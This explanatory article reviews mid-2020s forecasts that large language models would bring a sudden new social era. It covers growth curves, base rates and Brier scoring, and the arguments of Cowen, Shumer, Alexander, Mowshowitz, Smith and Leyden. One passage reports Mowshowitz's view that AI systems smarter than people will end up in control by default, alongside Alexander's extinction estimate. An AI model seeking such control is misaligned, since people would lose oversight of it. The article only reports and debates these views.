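# Forecasts of a Sudden Social Transition in the Mid-2020s: Language Models, Forecasting Methods and the Record of Earlier Predictions

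## What it means to forecast a new era

A new-era forecast is a prediction that society will move, within a few years of a stated date, into a condition unlike the one before. From about 2021, some essayists, futurists and AI researchers made such forecasts about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and several put the start of the change near 2024 or 2025. People were making similar forecasts long before language models existed. In 1960 a group of scientists published a formula for world population that reached infinity in November 2026, and in 1964 another group warned that automation would end the link between work and income.

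### The models that prompted the forecasts

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple arithmetic units, that predicts text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how such a network is trained. The network receives a passage with its last word missing, each word encoded as a list of numbers, and guesses the missing word. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the right word a little more probable next time. After enough text, the network can continue almost any passage, including one that opens with a question or a request for a computer program.

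OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, language software usually had to be trained on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model had to continue, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 scored 65% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, against an average of 57% among applicants. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension. The team also showed short news articles to about 80 Americans for each model and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers judged correctly 86% of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time when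 it was GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Two of these results encouraged people to make forecasts. A single model handled dozens of tasks without separate training for each, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly across eight models of increasing size. Anyone who expected companies to build larger models could therefore expect those models to be more capable.

OpenAI brought the technology to the public when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) treats that date as the start of record-breaking growth. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), human trainers had written sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and the company had used the rankings to tune the model. The post also warned that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers. The service was free. It passed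 a million users in five days, according to a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Business Insider reported. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so the November release mostly changed who could use it and how easily.

Two weeks later the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn published *The next decades might be wild* (mariushobbhahn, 2022), a scenario, or detailed story of one possible future. In it, mass adoption of AI comes only in the 2030s, and AI first raises world economic growth to 10% a year in 2040. By early April 2023, less than four months after publication, Hobbhahn had added a note calling these timelines too long. Many of the events set in the 2030s now seemed likely before 2030, including an AI that in effect makes most major decisions at a company like Google.

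### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for a new era in the mid-2020s runs as follows:

1. The capability of AI systems is rising fast.
2. The capability is general, so that one system can serve in a great many kinds of work.
3. People and firms will adopt the systems quickly.
4. Past some threshold, society reorganises abruptly instead of by degrees.
5. The threshold falls near 2024 or 2025.

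The conclusion depends on all five premises. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the conclusion 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The evidence for the premises is also uneven. GPT-3 supported the claims of rising and general capability, and ChatGPT supported the claim of quick adoption. Neither provided much evidence about whether society has a threshold, let alone when it would cross one.

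Capability is what a technology can do, adoption is how widely people use it, and social change is how far it alters work, institutions and daily life. A technology can be capable and widely adopted without causing much social change. Suppose that every office worker in a country started using a chatbot within a year and saved two hours a week. Forecasts of the chatbot's capability, generality and adoption would all have come true. But if employers kept the same departments, contracts and working hours, the country would have saved about 5% of its office time without entering a new era.

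The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that something like this is the normal course of events. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they separate invention (new methods, such as LLMs), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use), and argue that each has its own speed limit. Electricity, their main precedent, had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

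User counts can hide the same lag. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, faster early adoption than the personal computer had. But most of these people used it rarely, and it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Whether society has a threshold

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* makes a good case for a threshold, starting with the example of a virus. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies away; at 1.1 it spreads through the population. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection brings about 35 new cases at the lower rate and 259 at the higher one, so a small difference in the infection rate makes a large difference in the outcome. The essay proposes adaptability as the threshold for AI. Workers who lose a job to a machine have so far moved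 to tasks that no machine could do, but they will lose that option if AI can take up new tasks sooner than people can. The writer expects this within decades and calls predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic.

Crossing a threshold determines the direction of a change, but its speed depends on other things. If each patient with the virus infects 1.1 others on average, the number of new cases grows but takes more than seven rounds of infection to double.

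Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the threshold itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They think people can reform such bottlenecks, and criticise anyone who treats them as the end of the discussion. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) takes a position in between, arguing that technology rarely advances in large jumps but that uptake can feel sudden once a product reaches a certain quality.

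Much of this disagreement is about whether people or AI systems would do the reorganising. Owners and engineers had to redesign factories around the dynamo, which limited how fast electrification could go. The Second Thoughts essay describes imagined robots that build an industry on the asteroid Ceres, where there are no permits to obtain and no jobs to lose. Electricity is a good guide to AI systems if they mostly assist people inside existing organisations, but a poor one if they can found and run organisations themselves. GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT did not settle which would be the case.

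The transition may also have no single date. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes disruption by AI as a process already under way, and estimates that institutions would need more than a decade to absorb the systems in use even if all technical progress stopped. On that view, a forecaster can be right about the size of the change without being able to assign it to a particular year.

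### How a vague claim becomes a test

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls a 2017 meeting with someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley. The person pointed through a window at a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. The forecast was bad, but it included a place, a deadline and something to look for, so everyone can agree that it failed.

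A hypothetical forecast that "AI will transform work in the mid-2020s" is too vague to test. At the end of 2026, a believer could point to chatbots in every office and a sceptic could point to unchanged working hours, and they could not settle the disagreement from the forecast's wording. Adding a deadline, such as 31 December 2025, prevents the forecaster from explaining every failure as a delay, but the forecaster still has to define "transform". One way is to predict that, by that date, official statistics will put the average American working week below 30 hours. This is a resolution criterion, an observation fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. Finally, attaching a probability, such as 30%, lets other people score the forecast and stops the forecaster from later remembering it as more or less confident than it was.

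Forecasters like narrow milestones because they are easy to judge, but some are so narrow that reaching them means little. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Such an exam result would be evidence of capability, but it wouldn't show whether AI will replace professional workers, just as GPT-4's reported place among the top 10% on the American bar exam revealed little about its use in practising law. A forecast about society therefore needs to be judged by an observation of society, such as working hours.

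### Three shapes of growth

Many forecasters arrive at a date by measuring some quantity, such as computing power or economic output, and extending its curve. The forecast depends on the type of growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking and, unlike with an exponential, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth starts much like an exponential and then levels off towards a ceiling. In the table all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every two years, the hyperbola is 10 divided by (10 − years), and the S-curve has a ceiling of 20.

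| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 9.9 | 31 | 100 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 32 | no finite value | 12.5 |
| 16 | 256 | no finite value | 18.6 |

The hyperbola first doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within ten years. It stays below the exponential until the last few months of the decade. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbolic formula must stop working by the date when its value would become infinite.

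The S-curve presents a different problem, because forecasters often cannot distinguish it from an exponential using early data. After two years the S-curve is at 1.9 and the exponential is at 2, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 16 the exponential is almost 14 times as high.

An exponential curve also has no point where it suddenly turns upward, because it grows by the same percentage every year. The "knee" that people see in a chart moves when the chart's scale changes. A forecaster who predicts an abrupt change in society therefore has to base the threshold on something other than an exponential curve of capability.

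Choosing a curve takes judgement even with two thousand years of data. Second Thoughts calls the growth of world output "hyper-exponential", meaning that the percentage rate has risen over time. A reader replied that on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, the record looks like several exponentials joined end to end, with a single one since 1950. The choice affects forecast dates because an exponential can keep growing indefinitely, while a hyperbola, which is one kind of hyper-exponential curve, passes every level before a particular year.

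### Base rates

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. It gives the forecaster a starting probability, which new evidence then shifts. Suppose that abrupt social transitions happen about once a century, a 1% chance each year, and that some piece of evidence appears in 40% of years when a transition is coming and 2% of years when none is, making it 20 times more likely when a transition is coming. In 10,000 years, a transition would be coming in 100, and the evidence would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 198 of the other 9,900. So a transition would be coming in 40 of the 238 years with the evidence, or about 17%.

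The strong evidence raises the probability seventeenfold, but the transition is still unlikely. Both inputs are debatable. Counting only the rise of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution gives two events in roughly 10,000 years, or a base rate of 0.02% a year, which the same evidence raises to only 0.4%.

The factor of 20 is hard to defend, because a fluent chatbot with millions of users is to be expected both before an abrupt transition and in a world where AI spreads over decades, as electricity did. If the evidence is only three times likelier when a transition is coming, the 1% rises to about 3%. Double counting, by contrast, inflates the estimate. A forecaster who treats GPT-3 and ChatGPT as independent pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of 20, arrives at 80%, although OpenAI built ChatGPT on a direct successor of GPT-3.

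### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast's date has passed, the Brier score measures how far the stated probability was from what happened. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8² = 0.64 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Brier's original formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its scores are twice as large.

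Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.30 by calling it impossible and 0.46 by claiming 80% (lower is better). A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by always stating the base rate, which provides a baseline for judging other forecasters. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

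Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell only about half the time when the forecaster had put its chance at 80% or more. Good calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster who repeats the base rate every day can be well calibrated without showing which days are more likely to be wet.

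Weather forecasters can be tested on hundreds of rain forecasts, but a forecast of when a new era will begin can be tested only once. Someone who gave 2025 an 80% chance and was wrong gets a Brier score of 0.64, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about one in five of the events they give an 80% chance. Telling bad luck from bad judgement takes many forecasts from the same person. This is a good reason to prefer scenarios broken into dated claims, each with a probability, over essays that name a single year.

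## Arguments from historical comparison by Tyler Cowen and Matt Shumer

Forecasters without a trend to extrapolate can look for a similar event in the past and expect a similar outcome. Two widely read essays about AI and society use this method. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI to the printing press, and in February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared it to the Covid pandemic. Cowen gave almost no dates, while Shumer gave several, the first of which has already passed.

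### Cowen's premises

Cowen teaches at George Mason University and has blogged at Marginal Revolution since 2003. His argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on that blog, starts from two unusual conditions that he says Americans have lived under for all of his life. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology upset their lives. He writes that they have lived in a "bubble" outside history, except for those who remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam.

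His second premise is that AI ends the technological half of the bubble, starting around 2023. Cowen had long treated the quiet period, which he described in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, as temporary. By 2020, according to the Hudson Institute, he thought that advances in medicine, batteries, computing and remote work were ending it. The 2023 essay contains little evidence about language models, but his column from that January, which Jewish World Review carried, gives some idea of what had persuaded him. GPT-2 had not impressed him in 2019 and GPT-3 had intrigued him. ChatGPT impressed him a great deal, although it got a D on a colleague's undergraduate exam in labour economics. Many people he knew already relied on such models at work.

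The third premise is that nobody can predict the medium-term effects of a radical technology, though people can forecast the short-term ones imperfectly. Printing helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen thinks it may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He doubts that anyone in Gutenberg's day foresaw these effects, or that anyone at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw what coal and oil would do.

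Cowen concludes from this that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He also argues that the quiet period is going to end anyway, "probably pretty soon", so a country that refuses AI will face the upheaval without the benefits. He would rather Americans go ahead while they still lead China, and he sees no realistic prospect of an international agreement to slow down.

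### What could refute Cowen's forecast

The essay can coherently predict a large change without describing it, just as someone shuffling a pack of cards knows that the order will change without knowing the new order. But Cowen also predicts panic and disorientation, big gains and losses of fortune, particular trouble for the "chattering classes", and benefits that considerably outweigh the harms. The last prediction is hard to reconcile with his third premise, because if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, nobody can know that they will be good on balance. Cowen seems to rely on printing and fire having turned out well, which is a base rate drawn from a handful of cases.

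The forecast is also hard to test. "Pretty soon" sets no deadline, and the essay gives no measure of "truly radical" change.

Three years later, Cowen gave figures in a keynote in New York, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. He repeated that nobody in the room was old enough to have lived through a radical technological revolution. His grandmother, born in 1905, had seen cars, aeroplanes, radio and television arrive within 50 years. He predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and would raise American growth from 2% a year to 2.5%. He contrasted this with the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. He expects government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which he estimates make up 40% to 50% of the economy, to adjust very slowly.

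A few years of 10% growth would refute this forecast, as would an unemployment rate that climbed to 20% and stayed there. Confirming it would take far longer. An extra half point of annual growth makes an economy only about 5% larger after ten years. If growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points in any one year, even a 36-year average has a standard error of a quarter of a point, half the effect Cowen predicts.

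Cowen's later statements are weak support for a sudden transition. In Sana's podcast episode *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he says that adoption is a bigger bottleneck than the intelligence of the systems. He expects the new era to consist mostly of different jobs and a different ranking of people, with lawyers, consultants and finance partners losing status and people who take the initiative with AI gaining it.

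Cowen has also asked his opponents for the precision that his own 2023 essay lacked. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, mentions that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make forecasts that an investor could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off. People who expect AI to be very profitable first and disastrous later would naturally give such advice, so share prices may not distinguish the worriers from the optimists until late.

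### Whether ignorance is a reason for calm

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three readings of it.

On the first reading, the argument is that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay near that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that comforting. It is also unclear which base rate applies to AI. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, but by Alexander's count a more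 intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Some online writers call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

On the second reading, extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so its probability must be small. Alexander answers that the result depends on how finely someone divides the other outcomes. If the list has 100 outcomes, extinction gets 1%, and anyone who thinks up another 100 ways for the starship to be harmless cuts that to 0.5% without learning anything about the ship. On the third reading, an unproven danger counts as zero. He recalls that early in the Covid outbreak, doctors told people there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

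Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and fairly complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. But he also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and this rule has the same defect as the second reading. Three rival outcomes cannot each have a 50% chance, so the answer again depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Alexander also mostly does not answer Cowen's practical argument that the old stability is ending with or without AI.

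A claim of ignorance can imply a confident forecast. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, looks back on his failure to foresee generative AI. He used to say that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he thought this was radical uncertainty. But spreading the arrival date evenly over 3,000 years implies only a 1% chance of arrival in the next 30. Cowen's agnosticism has a similar effect when he treats every scenario as distant, because he then assigns a low probability to each one a critic raises.

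Zvi Mowshowitz, who also blogs about AI, answered Cowen almost line by line. He agreed that nothing in recent experience would prepare people for the speed of AI, but he disputed the third premise. He argued that a person who saw humans master fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate other animals, and that an observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have guessed that industrial nations would dominate the rest. His forecast for AI is equally broad. He expects systems that are smarter and faster than people, and that anyone can copy, to end up in control by default, whatever the details. His historical examples would be more convincing if he had quoted people who made those predictions at the time, since it is easy to say afterwards which parts of history were foreseeable.

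He also answered the practical argument. If he were told that he must one day board a plane that might not land, he said, he would delay boarding and work on aircraft safety in the meantime. By this analogy, people may still be able to choose the timing and safety of the change even if it is inevitable. Cowen would presumably reply that China will not wait, but that is a political claim, and comparisons with Gutenberg cannot settle it.

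Mowshowitz also points out that printing spread gradually, which matters for dating a new era. Between Gutenberg's press, around 1440, and the Reformation, most Europeans could have lived their whole lives without noticing much difference. The Reformation, one of the most dramatic consequences of printing, began about 77 years after the press, when Luther published his theses in 1517. Cowen's favourite comparison, taken literally, implies that AI's largest effects will come near the end of this century.

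### Whether Americans had lived in a bubble

The day after Cowen's post appeared, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) praised it on Twitter but strongly disagreed with its first premise, arguing that people had been living through radical technological change for more than a decade. He made the case at length that May in *How technology has changed the world since I was young*, on his blog Noahpinion. In 1990 people planned their journeys to avoid getting lost, formed most of their relationships with people who lived or worked nearby, and went to a library to see what a particular mountain looked like. Most of what they said was soon forgotten. Phones, search engines and social media changed all this.

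Smith was partly answering the economist Paul Krugman, who in 2011 had used the history of his own kitchen to argue that daily life had changed less since the 1950s than in the decades before. The kitchen's owners in 1957 had no microwave but otherwise lived much as Krugman did. In 1918, a horse-drawn wagon would have delivered ice to the house, there were no regular radio broadcasts, and nearly half of Americans lived on farms. deBoer agrees with Krugman in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. He writes that a traveller from 1926 would find 1976 nearly unrecognisable, whereas people in 2026 still heat their homes, travel, cook and build much as they did around 1970.

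DeBoer judges change by the material side of daily life, and Smith by how people meet, find their way and remember. Productivity statistics do not show who is right. Growth in output for a given amount of labour and capital has slowed since about 1973, which seems to support Cowen. But Smith cites work by the economist Dietz Vollrath showing that changes in education, migration and the age of the population could explain the whole slowdown. A technology may also change what people do all day without adding anything they would pay for.

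If Smith is right, Cowen's first premise is false, but AI could still bring a larger change than smartphones did. The objection counts more against the idea that a new era has a starting date. Smith says he barely noticed the changes from one year to the next, and felt their size only when he thought back to 1990. Nobody judged forecasts by whether they named the year the smartphone era began, because it didn't begin in any single year.

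Smith republished the essay on Noahpinion in early 2026 as *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime*, with a new preface. By then he thought AI had radically altered the software industry within a few months. He was still unsure whether AI or the internet had been the more wrenching change, but added that AI was only getting started. In June, Krugman (2026) wrote in *Technology and Social Change* that ChatGPT and its rivals may have spread faster than any major technology before them, but that their effect on productivity, jobs and wages was still unclear.

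### Shumer's essay and its deadlines

Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words, on 9 February 2026. Fortune ran a shorter version two days later as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). The essay had more than 80 million views by the time The Free Press asked believers and sceptics to respond in *Are We at an AI Precipice?*

Shumer opens with February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He says new techniques greatly sped up progress in 2025, and "something clicked" at the start of 2026.

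Shumer's essay contains more dates than Cowen's, but only some of its claims would satisfy a strict judge. The periods below start from its publication date.

| Falls due | Claim | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | If AI "even kind of works" at a task now, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months | Needs a list of tasks, which Shumer does not give |
| End of 2026 | The capability for massive disruption "could be here" | "Could" is compatible with any outcome |
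| February 2027 | The models of February 2026 will be obsolete | Fairly easy, but says little about society |
| 2026–2027 | AI will be much more intelligent than most people at almost every task | Needs agreed tests |
| 2027–2031 | AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Employment statistics could decide it, once someone defines "entry-level" |
| 2028–2031 | The years until then will be disorienting for most people | Needs a survey question fixed in advance |

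Two of the claims, on intelligence and on entry-level jobs, come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Shumer reports that many people in the industry think the jobs forecast is too cautious. At one point he also distinguishes AI's capability from its effects, saying that disruption will take some time to spread through the economy. He expects regulation, legal liability, licensing and personal trust to slow it, but says none of them offers permanent protection. These caveats are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with his opening, in which everything changes in three weeks.

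### Shumer's evidence and interests

Most of the evidence is Shumer's own experience. He says he can describe an app to an AI system in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that needs no corrections. The system writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks its buttons and fixes what does not work. A couple of months earlier, he still had to guide it. He also mentions the managing partner of a large law firm who uses AI for hours every day, and a week in which software companies lost $1 trillion in market value.

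The unabridged essay includes some evidence that other people can check. @IT's Japanese summary, *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, lists it: the release of two strong models on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and OpenAI's statement that its staff had used GPT-5.3 Codex to debug the model's own training.

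Smith's preface supports Shumer's claim about software, but the claim is harder to extend to other professions. Shumer says that AI companies worked on programming first because it speeds up the building of better AI, which would mean that law, medicine and accounting are next. But programming may instead have come first because its results are easy to check. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, while no such test shows whether a contract will hold up in court. In that case, other professions may take much longer to follow, or may follow only for the parts of their work that someone can check easily.

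Shumer also has money at stake. He is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite, and according to @IT he invests in start-ups that make AI infrastructure and developer tools. He is open about this interest, telling readers that he has spent six years building and investing in AI. But he also advises them to pay for AI subscriptions, use AI for an hour a day and follow his account for news of the best models, all of which benefits his industry and his own reputation. This doesn't make him wrong, but it makes his testimony weaker evidence than a measurement by someone with nothing to sell. He also confirmed to readers quoted in Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull’IA* that he used AI to help write the essay, though he insisted that the ideas were entirely his own.

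### Replies to Shumer

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both hold posts at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, replied in Fortune under a similar headline, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). They accept that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, and that people now need to adapt. They object mainly to the tone. They argue that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. They would rather see laws protecting a "right to compute", tax credits for training workers in AI, and more choice of schools.

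Chilson and Frazier also accuse Shumer of contradicting himself, because he says that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future but then describes building apps from a few sentences, as anyone could. The two statements are compatible, since millions of people drive cars without any say in how manufacturers design the next ones. Chilson and Frazier offer their own cases, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and a journalist who saves hours of editing. These cases show that AI is useful, but they are anecdotes, like Shumer's, and are equally weak evidence about the whole economy. Chilson and Frazier dispute his mood and his policy implications far more than his dates.

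Other critics disputed the evidence. In e-Discovery Team's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a lawyer agrees that models have improved quickly but calls the progress jagged, because they are very good at some tasks and weak at closely related ones. He especially disputes the often repeated claim that AI could pass the bar exam by 2023. Shumer had described the newest models as "a different thing entirely". Transformer's *Going in blind*, a newsletter issue published the day after the two models came out, found them remarkably capable but fully in line with the existing trend. If so, Shumer may have experienced steady progress as a jump because the models had just become good enough for his job.

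Shumer considerably weakened the forecast in a follow-up post, which Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* reproduces. He wrote that he had not meant to scare anyone, and that people deserved a warning "even if there's a small chance" that he was right. He also wrote that we might enter a very weird new world in the coming years, "or we may not". The essay had said "I know" about the next two to five years. If those years turn out to be ordinary, reading "I know" as 100% gives Shumer a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, while reading the "small chance" as 10% gives him an excellent score of 0.01.

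According to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer said on CNBC that his core message was that people at work should start using and experimenting with AI. That may be good advice even if his forecast is wrong, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that will never burn down. The advice therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks the forecast is to come true.

### What made Covid sudden

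In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón criticizes the comparison between AI and Covid. He argues that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. That is broadly right, but the change of March 2020 had several causes, and some of them apply in part to AI.

The first point of comparison is contagion. People catch and spread a virus without choosing to, but adopting AI usually involves a decision, and people can refuse. Shumer has a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons why AI will not work at his firm. Software can nevertheless spread more easily than a virus, since a company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days. Competition also resembles a slow contagion, because a firm that cuts its costs with AI puts pressure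 on its rivals to do the same. Access to AI can therefore spread as fast as an epidemic, or faster, but its use in serious work depends on many separate decisions.

The second cause was the doubling time. In March 2020 reported cases doubled about every three days in the worst-hit countries. At that rate, 100 cases become 12,800 in three weeks, after seven doublings. The AI trend that Shumer relies on is much slower. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, down from an earlier seven months. At the four-month rate, task length grows by about 13% in three weeks and takes more than two years to double seven times. This would still be very fast for a technology, but it gives firms and governments several budget cycles to notice and respond. The number of hospital patients also rose roughly in proportion to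 infections, but the number of people whose jobs change does not double when task length does.

Government orders were the third cause, and probably the most important for daily life. When offices and schools closed, most people in most countries had not yet caught the virus. Life changed because governments told people to stay at home (Italy did so nationally on 9 March, Britain on 23 March), and because employers and families were already acting out of caution. The orders affected nearly every occupation in the same week. No authority is going to order every firm to replace its accountants with AI at once, and many existing rules slow such changes by requiring a licensed person to sign off. Cowen's slow 40% to 50% of the economy consists largely of organisations that these rules protect.

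Financial markets come closest to an exception, because investors can all react to the same news at once, as they did when software shares lost $1 trillion in a week. But share prices reflect what investors expect to happen to companies, and those expectations may be wrong or may come years before people change how they work.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Shumer expects a permanent change, whereas much of what changed suddenly in 2020 was temporary. Schools closed quickly because governments could order them to, and governments could reopen them the same way. Lasting changes in work usually require new habits, contracts, training and equipment, which take time to develop.

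The comparison is right that some well-informed people saw the Covid pandemic coming in February 2020 while most of the public thought they were exaggerating, and people close to AI could be in the same position now. But warnings that turn out to be wrong also seem exaggerated at first, so that impression is no evidence either way. The people who were right about Covid had case counts and a measured rate of spread. The equivalent for AI would be measurements of capability and adoption, which anyone can examine without comparing AI to Covid.

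### How the choice of comparison sets the date

Three writers in this debate use Covid to make different points. Shumer uses it to show how quickly life can change, and Alexander to show that missing evidence is no proof of safety. Mowshowitz cites March 2020 as a counterexample to Cowen's claim that Americans had been living outside history. All three uses are legitimate, but only Shumer's requires AI to spread like a disease.

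The comparisons also imply very different timescales. Covid suggests a transition lasting about three weeks. Electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, took about 40 years to have a visible effect on productivity, and the Reformation came about 77 years after printing. The longest of these periods is more than a thousand times the shortest, so a writer who picks one comparison has largely settled the forecast before looking at any evidence about AI.

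A historical comparison helps predict timing when whatever set the pace in the first case is also present in the second. Factories took a long time to redesign, and a hospital or law firm that adopts AI faces a similar process, but a new company run mostly by AI systems faces almost none of it. If such companies take a large share of the market from established ones within a few years, the 40-year precedent no longer applies.

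## Peter Leyden's claim that a new era began in 2025

Cowen and Shumer each compared AI to earlier upheavals that came at no regular interval. The futurist Peter Leyden thinks such upheavals come every 80 years and that the latest began in 2025. Leyden is a former managing editor of the technology magazine Wired, where in 1997 he co-wrote "The Long Boom", a famous forecast of the next 25 years. Those years have passed, so readers can consider how that forecast turned out when judging his new one.

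### The Great Progression

Leyden introduced the idea in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, in a magazine article called "The Great Progression, 2025–2050". He speculated that by 2025 growing numbers of people would recognise that the world was changing fundamentally. He made a stronger claim when he relaunched the project as a series of essays in March 2025. In *What is The Great Progression*, he wrote that 2025 stood "a good chance" of being remembered as the exact boundary between two eras. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Great Progression*, due in April 2027, America reinvents itself every 80 years "almost like clockwork". A survey could have tested the 2022 claim, but historians won't be able to judge the later ones for decades.

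In Leyden's account, AI, clean energy and bioengineering reach tipping points at about the same time. Meanwhile the systems of the past 80 years break down, including fossil fuels, the bureaucratic welfare state and the postwar American-led order. A period of rapid building follows, lasting about 25 years, as it did from 1945 to 1970. Leyden expects the technologies to change the economy first, then society, and possibly civilisation.

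He also compares the present to the Enlightenment, which he dates from about 1680 to 1800. By his account, the new technologies of that period took 40 years to appear, the economy took another 40 to reorganise, and the political revolutions came last. This comparison conflicts with his own timetable. If the same intervals applied from 2012, the year he gives for the breakthrough in modern AI, the economy would begin to reorganise around 2052, after the Great Progression is over.

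### What Leyden means by a tipping point

Leyden describes a tipping point as the moment when enough people can see that a new tool is useful and adoption, after a slow start, begins to grow exponentially. In *A call to innovators in Silicon Valley and beyond*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in May 2025, he placed this moment on the standard adoption curve. The curve starts with innovators (conventionally the first 2.5% of users) and early adopters (the next 13.5%) before it reaches the majority.

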